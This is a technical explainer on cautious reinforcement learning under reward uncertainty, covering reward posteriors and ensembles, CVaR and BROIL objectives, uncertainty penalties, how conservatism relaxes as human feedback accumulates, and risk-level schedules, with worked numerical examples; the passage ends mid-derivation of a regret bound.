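# Relaxing conservatism as human feedback narrows uncertainty about the reward function

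## Cautious objectives under an uncertain reward

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a learning system searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward over time as possible. For many tasks, nobody can write down a reward function that captures what people want. Reward learning instead infers the function from human feedback, such as demonstrations of the task or judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Feedback is always limited, so many reward functions remain plausible, and a policy that scores well under one may score very poorly under another. A cautious system gives extra weight to the reward functions under which its policy would do badly. As feedback rules those functions out, the system can act more boldly, but it may become confident in a wrong reward function and drop its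 caution too early.

### Why feedback leaves many reward functions open

The simplest reason for uncertainty about the reward is scarce data. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) taught a simulated robot to pick up litter from three comparisons, each between two trajectories (recorded runs of behaviour) that a human had steered. The candidate reward functions were weighted sums of three features: being in the grey border area, being in the white interior, and picking up a piece of trash. Many weightings fit all three comparisons. Time in the white interior correlated with the human's preferences without being the reason for them, so reward functions that partly reward the robot for staying there also fit the data.

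More data does not always narrow uncertainty about the reward. A demonstrator who acts optimally shows which actions are best but not by how much. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Every such set includes a reward of zero everywhere, since it makes all policies equally good. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what stays ambiguous for several kinds of feedback even with infinite data. One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Along a trajectory these additions cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state, so they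 never change which action is best and no number of demonstrations can reveal them.

Comparisons between trajectories give more information about the reward. In the usual model, a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B)))), where G is the return, the total discounted reward of a trajectory, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that, under this model, unlimited comparisons determine every trajectory's return up to an additive constant. This is enough to identify the optimal policy, though it may not determine the reward function itself.

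Ambiguity about the reward does no harm if every remaining reward function leads to the same policy. Skalse and colleagues found that this holds for most kinds of feedback as long as the environment stays fixed and the goal is an optimal policy. The ambiguity can do serious harm when the system moves to a different environment. If rewards may depend on the state an action leads to, a reward function learned from demonstrations in one environment can take any expected value in a second environment wherever their dynamics differ. The result for fixed environments also assumes infinite data, which no real system has. In practice, caution is needed in situations that the feedback never covered and where the remaining reward functions lead to different actions.

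### The reward posterior and the reward ensemble

A Bayesian learner keeps track of this ambiguity with a reward posterior, the probability distribution over candidate reward functions after the human feedback received so far. The learner starts from a prior P(R) and multiplies it by the probability of the observed feedback D under each candidate:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

For demonstrations, the standard likelihood makes the probability of action a in state s proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the return from taking a and then acting optimally under R. This allows for expert mistakes but makes them less likely the more return they lose. Researchers can seldom compute the posterior exactly, so they usually draw samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves at random through the candidate reward functions and visits each in proportion to its probability. They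 then use the samples, perhaps 2,000 reward functions with equal weight, as an approximation of the posterior.

Sampling is slow because many methods solve a new planning problem for each candidate reward function, and faster approximations can misstate the uncertainty. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* on 100 random gridworlds, toy environments of 64 squares with a reward on each. Their own approximation, QVIRL, produced 90% credible intervals that contained a square's true reward 90% of the time. For AVRIL, an earlier fast method, the figure was 52%, so a cautious rule applied to its posterior would badly underestimate the risk.

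For the large neural networks that score language models' answers, the common substitute for a posterior is the spread of scores across a reward ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately on the same or similar feedback. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five models with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which affects the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. Disagreement among the five indicates that the data did not determine the score. Agreement is weaker evidence that the score is right, since models with so much in common can share a mistake.

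### Value at risk, CVaR and the tail fraction

For a fixed policy, each reward function in the posterior gives an expected return, so uncertainty about the reward becomes a distribution of possible returns, X. Value at risk (VaR) at tail fraction q is the return at the upper edge of the worst fraction q of that distribution. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return within the worst fraction q. At q = 1, CVaR is the mean of X, and as q shrinks towards 0, it approaches the worst return the posterior allows.

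In a navigation task from Javed and colleagues, a robot can reach its goal faster by crossing grey ground, but it does not know how much each step there adds to its reward. The prior puts probability 0.4 on +50, 0.3 on +40, 0.2 on zero, 0.05 on −40 and 0.05 on −500. The mean is +5, so a risk-neutral planner crosses. At q = 0.10 the CVaR of a step is (0.05 · (−500) + 0.05 · (−40)) / 0.10 = −270. At q = 0.5 it is still −38, and it turns positive only above q = 0.9. At q = 0.08, VaR is −40, while CVaR is about −328. VaR would stay at −40 even if the −500 were −5,000, because it does not depend on how far rewards fall below the q-quantile.

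CVaR comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, gave a technique for optimising a portfolio's CVaR while calculating its VaR at the same time. Their formula, adapted to returns where low is bad, is:

CVaR_q(X) = max over σ of { σ − (1/q) · E[max(0, σ − X)] }

For a smooth distribution, the best σ is the VaR. The formula also works for a list of samples, which is the form most reward posteriors take.

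Papers label the risk level in opposite ways, and a reader who mixes them up will mistake a bold setting for a cautious one. When the level is stated as the tail fraction q, a smaller number is more cautious. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, write α for the share of the distribution outside the tail, so their α = 0.95 means q = 0.05. Javed and colleagues and *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follow the same convention. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, write CVaR with a subscript of 0.1 for the worst 10%, so their 0.1 is q, as is the 0.1 in Bajgar and colleagues.

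### BROIL: mixing the average with the tail

Earlier methods for learning from demonstrations mostly optimised either for the average or most likely reward function or for the worst one. Brown and colleagues put the average and the bad tail into one objective, which they named BROIL after the title of their paper:

maximise over policies π: λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_q[ψ(π, R)]

R is a reward function drawn from the posterior, and ψ measures how well the policy does under R. The user chooses q, which sets how far into the tail to look, and the weight λ, which runs from 0, where only the tail counts, to 1, where only the average counts.

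For a small environment with known dynamics this becomes a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly even at large sizes. The trick is to search over visit counts instead of policies. Let u(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The return under a sampled reward function Rᵢ is the sum of Rᵢ(s, a) · u(s, a), which is linear in u, and so are the equations that force the counts to respect the environment's dynamics. The only kink is the max(0, ·) inside CVaR. One helper variable zᵢ per sample removes it. With N samples of equal weight:

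maximise: λ · (1/N) · Σᵢ ψᵢ(u) + (1 − λ) · (σ − (1/(qN)) · Σᵢ zᵢ)

subject to: zᵢ ≥ σ − ψᵢ(u), zᵢ ≥ 0, u ≥ 0, and the dynamics equations

Dividing each u(s, a) by the total for its state gives the probability of each action. Solving a grid of 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop. This shortcut isn't available for VaR, because optimising a policy for VaR under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves large cases efficiently. Brown and colleagues cite *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) for that result.

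The choice of ψ determines what a cautious policy guards against. If ψ is the policy's return under R, caution means guarding against any low return. If ψ is that return minus the demonstrator's return under the same R, which measures regret against a baseline, caution means staying close to what a human has already shown to be acceptable. Brown and colleagues compared the two on a small grid with white and red cells of unknown reward, where the single demonstration crossed only white cells. At q = 0.05 and λ = 0, the policy built on absolute return still took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might also have low reward, which would make a long detour over them bad too. The regret-based policy avoided red cells altogether. If white cells have low reward, the demonstrator's return falls too, so that possibility counts little against copying the demonstrator, whereas crossing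 red cells is a risk the demonstrator never took. As λ rose, the regret-based policy also began to cut through red cells.

In their machine-replacement example, a factory machine ages through four states, and in each state the operator can replace its parts or do nothing. Replacement has a cost drawn from a normal distribution. Doing nothing has a low expected cost but a long tail of very high costs, and the tail grows as the machine ages. There are no demonstrations, so the 2,000 sampled reward functions come from the prior. With q = 0.01, the tail is the worst 20 of them.

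- At λ = 1 the policy never replaces anything, because doing nothing is cheaper on average.
- As λ falls, the policy starts to randomise and replaces parts some of the time.
- At λ = 0 it replaces parts with some probability in the second and third states and always in the fourth.

Randomising between the two actions is a hedge, because both have uncertain rewards and a mixture limits exposure to either. The policies with λ below 1 had much thinner tails of bad outcomes and only slightly lower expected return.

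The linear program needs a finite list of states and a known model of the environment. Javed and colleagues removed both requirements with PG-BROIL, which improves a policy by gradient steps. At each step the algorithm runs the current policy, scores the same runs under every sampled reward function, and finds σ, the return at the edge of the tail. It then multiplies each reward function's contribution to the update by λ, plus (1 − λ)/q if the policy's return under that function is at or below σ. With λ = 0.5 and q = 0.05, the contribution of a reward function in the tail is multiplied by 10.5 and that of any other by 0.5. The extra computation requires no extra runs in the environment. On the grey-ground task the policy crossed directly at high λ and went almost entirely around at low λ. Training became unstable near λ = 0 because so few reward functions contribute much to the update there.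 The λ = 0 policy did worse than the λ = 0.2 policy on both the average and the tail.

### Penalties on disagreement

Work on language models mostly uses a simpler device. An uncertainty penalty is an amount subtracted from the estimated reward that grows with the spread of the posterior or ensemble. Coste and colleagues compared two cautious ways of combining the ensemble's scores R₁, …, R_k for a response:

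- the mean of the scores minus c times their variance, where someone has to choose the coefficient c;
- the minimum of the scores, which has no coefficient to choose.

The mean offers little protection, because a single ensemble member that greatly overrates a response raises the average, and training can exploit that. The minimum avoids this problem as long as at least one member does not overrate the response.

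Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived one formula that covers all of these rules. Imagine an adversary who can replace the distribution p of a response's reward with another distribution, but who pays τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a measure of how far the replacement departs from p. The lowest value that the adversary can reach, payment included, is the entropic value of the reward r:

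entropic value = −τ · log E[exp(−r/τ)]

When τ is very large, the penalty for departing from p dominates and the value tends to the mean. As τ approaches 0, the adversary can put all the weight on the most pessimistic member, and the value tends to the minimum. Between these limits, the formula expands into the mean minus variance/(2τ), plus terms for skew and tail heaviness. The skew and tail terms vanish for a Gaussian distribution, so the variance penalty is then exact, with c = 1/(2τ). Hahami and colleagues tie τ to the coefficient on the KL penalty that language model training already uses to keep the trained model close to its starting point.

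The scores from a real ensemble need not follow a Gaussian distribution. If eight of ten members score a response at +2 and two score it at −2, the mean is 1.2, the variance is 2.56 and the minimum is −2.

| τ | Entropic value | Mean − variance/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At mild caution the two columns agree. At τ = 0.25 the variance-penalized score falls below the scores of all ten members, so no weighting of them could produce it. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance form as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of members is too few to estimate the shape of a distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. They reserve the minimum for cases where the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong, and suggest CVaR for heavy tails. The rules' penalties also shrink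 at different rates as members come to agree.

BROIL scores a whole policy under each reward function and then looks at the worst of those totals, whereas ensemble penalties act on each response separately. The minimum may therefore come from different ensemble members for different responses, so a policy's overall reward can be lower than it would be under any single member. This makes taking the minimum more conservative than assuming the worst model is right.

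### What caution costs

Conservatism is the amount by which a criterion values an action below its mean estimated reward because the reward is uncertain. This reduction protects the system if the true reward function is one of the bad ones in the tail, but otherwise it lowers return with no benefit. On the grey ground, the prior gives a 70% probability that crossing earns +40 or +50 a step, yet a planner that considers only the worst tenth of the distribution goes around the ground even when one of those rewards is the true one. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car so cautious that it never merges onto a busy highway.

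Caution can also raise the return when the average reward function is misleading. In Javed and colleagues' litter task, a policy optimised for the posterior mean reward collected 1.6 pieces of trash per episode, while one trained with PG-BROIL on the same posterior at q = 0.05 collected 8.4. PG-BROIL did better because many sampled reward functions gave no credit for loitering in the white area. The reported result uses the best λ they found (0.8), which favours PG-BROIL, but the gap is large.

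A cautious policy can never have a higher expected return under the posterior than the policy that maximizes that return. Bajgar and colleagues measured the loss in expected return from caution at q = 0.10 in their gridworlds, on a scale where a random policy earns 0 and the optimal policy earns 100 under the true reward. They evaluated every policy against the same accurately sampled posterior.

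| Posterior used to plan | Criterion | True return | Expected return under posterior | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate samples | Mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Accurate samples | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL approximation | Mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL approximation | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |

With accurate samples, caution lowered expected return by 4.4 points and improved the tail by 2.2, with no visible loss under the true reward. With the approximate posterior, it lowered expected return by 16.8 points and improved the tail by 0.7, well within the margin of error. QVIRL's posterior was well calibrated overall, so the problem is probably in its tail, which CVaR relies on.

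Xu and colleagues found a steeper trade-off in a simulated walking robot. Switching from the mean to CVaR at q = 0.10 lowered the average return from −1,768 to −1,896 and raised the average of the worst tenth of episodes from −2,635 to −2,215. The worst episodes reflect random disturbances in the environment as well as uncertainty about the reward, so these figures only roughly measure the trade-off from being cautious about the reward.

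In the gridworld study, the policy that is optimal under the true reward had a CVaR of −4.1 at q = 0.10, compared with 62.1 for the cautious policy and −17.1 for acting at random. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the optimal policy moves freely through the rest, where the posterior still allows for heavy losses. A cautious system would therefore reject the best available policy, and with q held fixed, only feedback about those squares can change that.

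## How a fixed level of caution relaxes by itself

An agent's conservatism depends on the spread of its reward posterior. Feedback narrows the posterior, so the agent becomes less conservative even if nobody changes the tail fraction or the penalty coefficient. This automatic relaxation is faster under some criteria than others, and it only affects actions whose rewards the feedback helps estimate.

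### CVaR under a Gaussian posterior

Suppose the posterior for an action's value is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. Write the value as X = m + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable with density φ and cumulative distribution function Φ. The worst fraction q of outcomes are those where Z falls below z = Φ⁻¹(q). The derivative of φ(t) is −t·φ(t), so the average of Z over that region is −φ(z)/q, which gives:

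CVaR_q(X) = m − c(q) · s, where c(q) = φ(Φ⁻¹(q)) / q

The multiplier c(q) is about 2.67 at q = 0.01, 2.06 at q = 0.05, 1.27 at q = 0.25, 0.80 at q = 0.5, and zero at q = 1. The designer sets c(q) by choosing q, while s depends on the data. BROIL's mixture of mean and CVaR becomes m − (1 − λ)·c(q)·s, so λ rescales the penalty without changing how it depends on the data.

If each label is a rating of the action's value with independent Gaussian noise of variance v, and the prior variance is s₀², then the posterior variance after n labels is 1/(1/s₀² + n/v), which is close to v/n once n is large. The CVaR penalty therefore shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many labels, while a variance penalty shrinks as 1/n and takes about twice as many. The penalty in the entropic value also shrinks as 1/n if τ stays fixed, because under a Gaussian posterior it is proportional to the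 variance.

These rates do not depend on the Gaussian assumption. Wu, Zhu and Zhou (2016), in *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization*, derived both rates for a general class of models with finitely many unknown parameters, in the limit of plentiful data. They also point out that with only around 20 data points and a tail of 1%, the penalty can outweigh the mean, so the agent mostly picks the action it is least uncertain about.

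### A worked example

An agent chooses between a safe action known to be worth 1.0 and an uncertain action with a posterior mean of 1.5. The prior and the label noise both have a standard deviation of 1, so the posterior standard deviation after n labels is s = 1/√(1 + n). The posterior mean stays at 1.5 to isolate the effect of narrowing uncertainty.

A risk-neutral agent takes the uncertain action from the start. A CVaR agent takes it once 1.5 − c(q)/√(1 + n) exceeds 1.0, which means n > 4c(q)² − 1. At q = 0.05 this threshold is 16.02, so the agent switches after 17 labels. At q = 0.25 it is 5.46, so the switch comes after 6.

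For comparison, the table also includes a variance penalty and a five-member minimum. The variance penalty has a coefficient of 2.06, so that it starts at the same size as the CVaR penalty at q = 0.05. For the five-member minimum, the ensemble members are treated as independent draws from the posterior, so the lowest lies 1.16 standard deviations below the mean on average. The last column gives the posterior probability, at the moment of switching, that the uncertain action is worse than the safe one.

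| Criterion | Value with 0 labels | With 17 labels | With 99 labels | Labels before switching | Chance of a bad switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, q = 0.05 | −0.56 | 1.01 | 1.29 | 17 | 1.7% |
| CVaR, q = 0.25 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 6 | 9.3% |
| Variance penalty | −0.56 | 1.39 | 1.48 | 4 | 13.2% |
| Minimum of five (average) | 0.34 | 1.23 | 1.38 | 5 | 11.0% |

The variance-penalised agent starts out as cautious as the stricter CVaR agent but relaxes after 4 labels instead of 17. The difference grows when the actions are closer in value. With a posterior mean of 1.25, the variance-penalised agent needs 8 labels and the CVaR agent at q = 0.05 needs 68.

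A penalty that shrinks as 1/n also stops protecting against overestimates. Under CVaR at q = 0.05, the posterior probability that the action's true value lies below its penalised value is about 2% at every n. Under the variance penalty, this probability rises from 2% with no labels to 42% after 99 labels. The likely error is then only about 0.1, which may be tolerable for a single choice. It is more of a concern when an optimiser searches thousands of actions, because the search tends to select actions whose values are overestimated.

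*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* includes a lemma showing that the expected minimum of k draws is at least the CVaR at q = 1/k, so taking the minimum of five members is on average no more cautious than using q = 0.2. In the Gaussian case, their minimum matches q of about 0.3 on average. Individual ensembles vary a lot. With no labels, 16% of five-member ensembles would have every member above 1.0 and would take the uncertain action immediately, and after 17 labels 8% would still refuse it. Real reward ensembles may behave differently, because members trained on the same data need not spread out like posterior draws.

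The example holds the posterior mean fixed and assumes that people give ratings. In practice, the mean moves as labels arrive. If the uncertain action's true value is drawn from the prior, the agent at q = 0.05 prefers that action in about 51% of cases after 17 labels. With unlimited labels, the share approaches 69%, the prior probability that the uncertain action is better. People also often give comparisons instead of ratings. Under the logistic preference model with β = 1, a comparison with the safe action carries a little under a quarter as much information as one of these ratings, so the switch at q = 0.05 would take nearly 70 comparisons.

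### Worst cases over fixed and shrinking sets

A planner that guards against the worst hypothesis in a fixed set does not automatically become less cautious as feedback accumulates. Suppose the uncertain action could be worth anything from −2 to 5. As long as the posterior density is positive across that range, the worst case remains −2, even after a thousand labels. Wu and colleagues make the more general point that pushing the tail fraction to zero gives the worst case over the whole parameter set, whatever the data. Noisy feedback seldom makes a hypothesis impossible, so someone has to supply a rule for discarding hypotheses that have become implausible.

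CVaR gives such hypotheses less weight but doesn't drop them. On the grey ground of the earlier navigation task, a reward of −500 with posterior probability p below q contributes −500·p/q to the CVaR. When the list of hypotheses is finite, as it is here, each informative label multiplies the odds of a false hypothesis by a factor that is on average below 1. The false hypothesis's contribution to the CVaR therefore falls roughly geometrically, much faster than 1/√n.

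Confidence sets supply an explicit discarding rule. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked this out for preference learning. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, θ·φ(s, a), and that people's choices follow the logistic model. Their method fits the weights by maximum likelihood, then keeps every weight vector within a certain radius of the fitted one, θ̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie within this radius:

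radius = C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (h²n) + εB² )

Here n is the number of comparisons, C is a constant, B bounds the length of the weight vector, and ε is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. h is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward the model allows. The method measures distance using Σ, the average over comparisons of the outer product of the feature difference with itself. Differences along well-compared features therefore count for more.

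A policy's cautious value is the lowest value that any weight vector in the set gives it. Minimising a linear function over an ellipsoid has a closed form. If f is the policy's average feature vector minus a reference vector, then:

cautious value = f·θ̂ − radius · √( fᵀ(Σ + εI)⁻¹f )

If ε is set in proportion to 1/n, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, the radius shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate as for CVaR. Under a Gaussian posterior, CVaR at a fixed q equals the worst case over an ellipsoid whose radius is c(q) posterior standard deviations, so a fixed tail fraction acts like a worst case over a set that shrinks with the data. The radius in the confidence-set method also grows with the number of features, because the set has to contain the whole true weight vector.

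The reference vector is needed because comparing two actions gives information only about the features on which they differ. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), where a comparison gives information about the second feature but not the first. Without a reference, the penalty for the first action can become arbitrarily large as ε approaches zero. With the second action as the reference, the square-root factor is at most 1. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

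The amount of feedback needed to reach a given radius depends heavily on the slope h. When one option is far better than the other, people almost always choose it, and their answers reveal little about the size of the difference. If the largest allowed reward rises from 1 to 5, 1/h rises from about 5 to about 150, and matching the old radius takes almost 900 times as many comparisons. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses a tighter bound, in which the squared radius scales with 1/h instead of 1/h², so the same change requires about 30 times as many. Its information matrix is a running sum and its radius grows with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the penalty falls at nearly the same 1/√n rate. Both bounds are worst-case, and typical data may require fewer comparisons.

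Zhu and colleagues also show why some penalty is necessary. They construct a problem with four actions in which a policy that trusts the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for every n above 1. The penalised policy's loss falls as 1/√n with high probability. They prove that no method can beat a rate of √(d/n), up to a constant, across all problems with a given level of data coverage. The learned policy's error can shrink this slowly, so a penalty that falls as 1/n can become smaller than the error it is meant to cover.

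### The asymptotic normality theorem

The calculations so far concern a single choice or a single total return. Wang and Zhou, in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result for sequential decisions, where the agent applies CVaR at every step. In their setting the agent knows the reward but not the transition probabilities, which say where each action leads. For a fixed policy, with N observed transitions and their risk level converted to q, the theorem reads:

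√N · (I − γP)(V_cautious − V) → Normal( −γ · c(q) · σ, diag(γ²σ²) )

The arrow means that the distribution of the left-hand side approaches the one on the right as N grows. The terms are as follows.

- V lists the policy's true value from each state, and V_cautious lists the values computed with CVaR over the posterior.
- P holds the true transition probabilities under the policy, and γ is the discount factor. Multiplying by (I − γP) isolates the part of the value gap that arises in one step from each state.
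- −γ·c(q)·σ is the downward bias. Its multiplier c(q) is the one from the Gaussian formula, so the bias vanishes at q = 1 and grows without limit as q approaches 0.
- σ(s)² is the variance of the next state's value, divided by the share of the data that comes from state s. A state that supplies 1% of the data has a one-step bias five times that of an otherwise similar state that supplies 25%.
- diag(γ²σ²) describes ordinary estimation error, which is as likely to raise the value as to lower it.

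The bias and the error both decay as 1/√N, so their ratio stays at c(q). At q = 0.05, the one-step value from a state is too high only about 2% of the time, however much data the agent has. The total bias is the sum of these one-step penalties along the policy's future path. If every state had the same penalty and γ were 0.8, the total would be five times the one-step penalty.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a deterministic reward and independent observations of each transition. It also requires that, for each state, the share of the data in which the policy's action is taken from that state converge to a positive number. The proof uses a flat prior, though Wang and Zhou say that any positive prior would work.

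The result was tested on Frozen Lake, a game in which a player crosses a slippery four-by-four grid with four holes. Over 500 repetitions, the scaled gap between the cautious and true values at one state approached the predicted normal distribution. The game has only 16 states and the datasets contained 10,000 to 1,000,000 transitions, so the test confirms the limit but shows little about how well the formula works when data are scarce.

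Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, proved a similar theorem with a quantile of the posterior in place of CVaR. The bias again decays as 1/√N, but it can make the agent either pessimistic or optimistic, depending on whether the quantile is low or high. They also assume the reward is known, but state that their approach extends to unknown rewards.

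### From unknown transitions to unknown rewards

Wang and Zhou's sequential theorem does not cover a learned reward function, but the central step of its proof does carry over. That step uses the one-stage theorem of Wu and colleagues, which holds for unknown parameters of any kind, including reward weights. Wu and colleagues work with costs, so the sign flips for rewards. For a fixed policy and n independent labels, the average shortfall of the CVaR below the true return is approximately:

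c(q) · √( gᵀ J⁻¹ g / n )

The vector g measures how sensitive the policy's return is to each reward parameter. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, g is the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. The matrix J is the Fisher information, which measures how much information one label provides about the parameters. BROIL applies CVaR once to the whole return, so it fits this one-stage form directly.

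The conditions are harder to meet for rewards than for transitions. The true parameters must lie within the set the learner considers, and the data must be able to distinguish any two candidates. Demonstrations fail the second condition because they cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only by potential shaping. J is singular in such a direction, and more demonstrations never concentrate the posterior along it. The penalty still falls to zero if the direction does not affect the quantity the agent evaluates. For example, an unknown constant added to every return cancels when the agent measures regret against a baseline.

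### Relaxation is local

Labels about one kind of situation do not narrow the posterior for another unless the two share features. Wang and Zhou's work includes a setting that makes this easy to calculate, in which only the reward is unknown. An action's expected reward in a situation with features x is x·θ, each observed reward has Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν, and the posterior standard deviation of x·θ is:

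s(x) = ν · √( xᵀV⁻¹x ), where V = I + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

With two features, ν = 1, and 100 labels that all come from situations with x = (1, 0), s is 0.10 for a new situation of the same type. For x = (0, 1), s is still 1, its value before any labels, and for an equal mixture of the two, scaled to length 1, it is 0.71. If the posterior mean were 1.5 in all three situations, the action's CVaR at q = 0.05 would be 1.29, −0.56 and 0.03, respectively. An agent with a safe option worth 1.0 would take the uncertain action only in the familiar situation.

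The confidence-set penalty behaves the same way. In a direction that no comparison covers, Σ contributes nothing, so the square-root factor for a vector of length 1 is 1/√ε. With ε proportional to 1/n, that factor grows as √n and exactly offsets the shrinking radius. At the recommended ε, the penalty is √2·C·B, which does not depend on n.

Uncertainty narrows locally even when rewards are not linear. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) bounds the total squared error of the estimated reward differences for a general class of reward functions. The bound does not grow with the number of comparisons, n, so the average squared error per comparison falls as 1/n. But the total covers only the pairs that people compared, and a pair unlike any of them could still have a large error. Steier's survey of performance guarantees, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), likewise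 concludes that poor coverage in a fixed dataset can make a guarantee worthless, however simple the model is.

Caution can prevent the feedback that would relax it. The running example assumes that people keep labelling the uncertain action while the agent refuses to take it. This is realistic if they can judge recordings, simulations or written descriptions of the action. If they can label only what the agent does, an agent at q = 0.05 never receives a label for the action, so its valuation stays at −0.56.

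Wang and Zhou observed a milder form of this in a simulated task with ten actions, where their algorithm also explored by sampling from the posterior. Among the settings they compared, q = 0.1 had the lowest cumulative loss after about 50,000 rounds and the highest after 200,000. Song and colleagues conclude more generally that fixed conservatism is useful while data are scarce but can later hinder the exploration an agent needs to find the best policy.

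## Schedules that change the risk level or the penalty

In the CVaR penalty c(q)·s, feedback shrinks only the posterior standard deviation s. A schedule also changes the designer's setting, by raising the tail fraction q, shifting BROIL's weight λ towards the average, or lowering a penalty coefficient. Published schedules depend on elapsed time, visit counts, measured uncertainty or measured performance. They come from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent knows or observes its reward and is mainly unsure about the environment. Some fail when the reward is unknown.

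### Elapsed time

A time-driven schedule uses a fixed formula to set q from the number of training steps or episodes, so q doesn't depend on the agent's situation. In *DRL-ORA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried this on CartPole, a simulated task in which an agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. They raised q linearly from 0.1 to 0.9 and then lowered it back to 0.1. The agent scored higher than with any fixed level they compared. They justify the increase by arguing that an agent should hedge while the environment is unfamiliar and pursue reward once it has experience. The later decrease does not fit the idea that experience should only make an agent bolder.

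The weakness of a time-driven schedule is that it relaxes the agent's caution whether or not the agent has learned anything. If the people labelling the agent's behaviour stop after the tenth label, the reward posterior stops changing. With a fixed q, the agent then stays exactly as cautious as before, but a time-driven schedule keeps relaxing. The designer also has to guess the right pace before training starts.

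### Time and visit counts: the adaptive quantile schedule

Song and colleagues use a schedule that combines elapsed time with a count of how often the agent has tried each action. Their agent knows the reward but not the transition probabilities, and it values an action by a posterior quantile instead of CVaR. A schedule that raises the quantile q past about 0.5, the median, takes the agent from neutral to optimistic, so that it prefers actions because they are uncertain. A CVaR schedule cannot do this, because CVaR never values an action above its mean.

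For action a in state s, the level is:

q_k(s, a) = max{ 1 − δ · r_k(s, a) · g_k, q_min }, where g_k = ln(2k)/√k

- k numbers the pseudo-episodes, which are stretches of interaction between one replanning and the next.
- r_k(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken a in s, divided by the average over all state–action pairs. An untried pair counts as one visit.
- δ sets how strongly the level responds to the other two factors.
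- q_min is the lowest level the schedule allows. It limits how cautious the agent can become, and does nothing to keep caution in place later.

The task never ends and has no natural moment to replan, so the algorithm divides it into pseudo-episodes. After each step, it continues the current pseudo-episode with probability γ, the discount factor, and otherwise starts a new one. The average length is therefore 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10 steps at γ = 0.9, and the undiscounted sum of rewards in a pseudo-episode has the same expected value as the discounted return. At the start of each pseudo-episode, the agent updates its posterior, computes a level for every state–action pair, solves for the best policy under those levels, and follows that policy until the next pseudo-episode begins.

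The table shows the formula with δ = r = 1 and q_min ignored. The last column converts each level into the number of standard deviations added to the mean under a Gaussian posterior.

| Pseudo-episode k | Level q | Standard deviations added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 0.05 | −1.62 |
| 20 | 0.18 | −0.93 |
| 50 | 0.35 | −0.39 |
| 100 | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| 121 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | +0.71 |
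| 10,000 | 0.90 | +1.29 |

The agent is less conservative in the first pseudo-episode than in the tenth because g_k rises until k = 4 before it falls. From k = 3 to k = 6 the formula gives a negative level, so the agent uses q_min instead. After that the level rises steadily, passes the median near k = 120, and continues to rise.

The formula for g_k comes from a proof about exploration. At level q, the posterior probability that an action's true value exceeds its estimate is at most 1 − q, and the schedule keeps 1 − q at or below δ·r·g_k. The relative visit counts r average 1, so over S states and A actions these probabilities add up to at most δ·SA·g_k. This total tends to zero as k grows, so the probability that the agent overestimates the best achievable value approaches 1. Proofs for optimistic algorithms rely on this property because an agent that overestimates an untried option will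 try it and learn more about its true value.

Regret is the total value an agent loses by not following the optimal policy. Song and colleagues bound its average over the prior. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on q_min, the bound for T ≥ S²A steps is:

√(SAT)/(1 − γ)² + δ·SA·√T/(1 − γ)² + SA/(1 − γ)³

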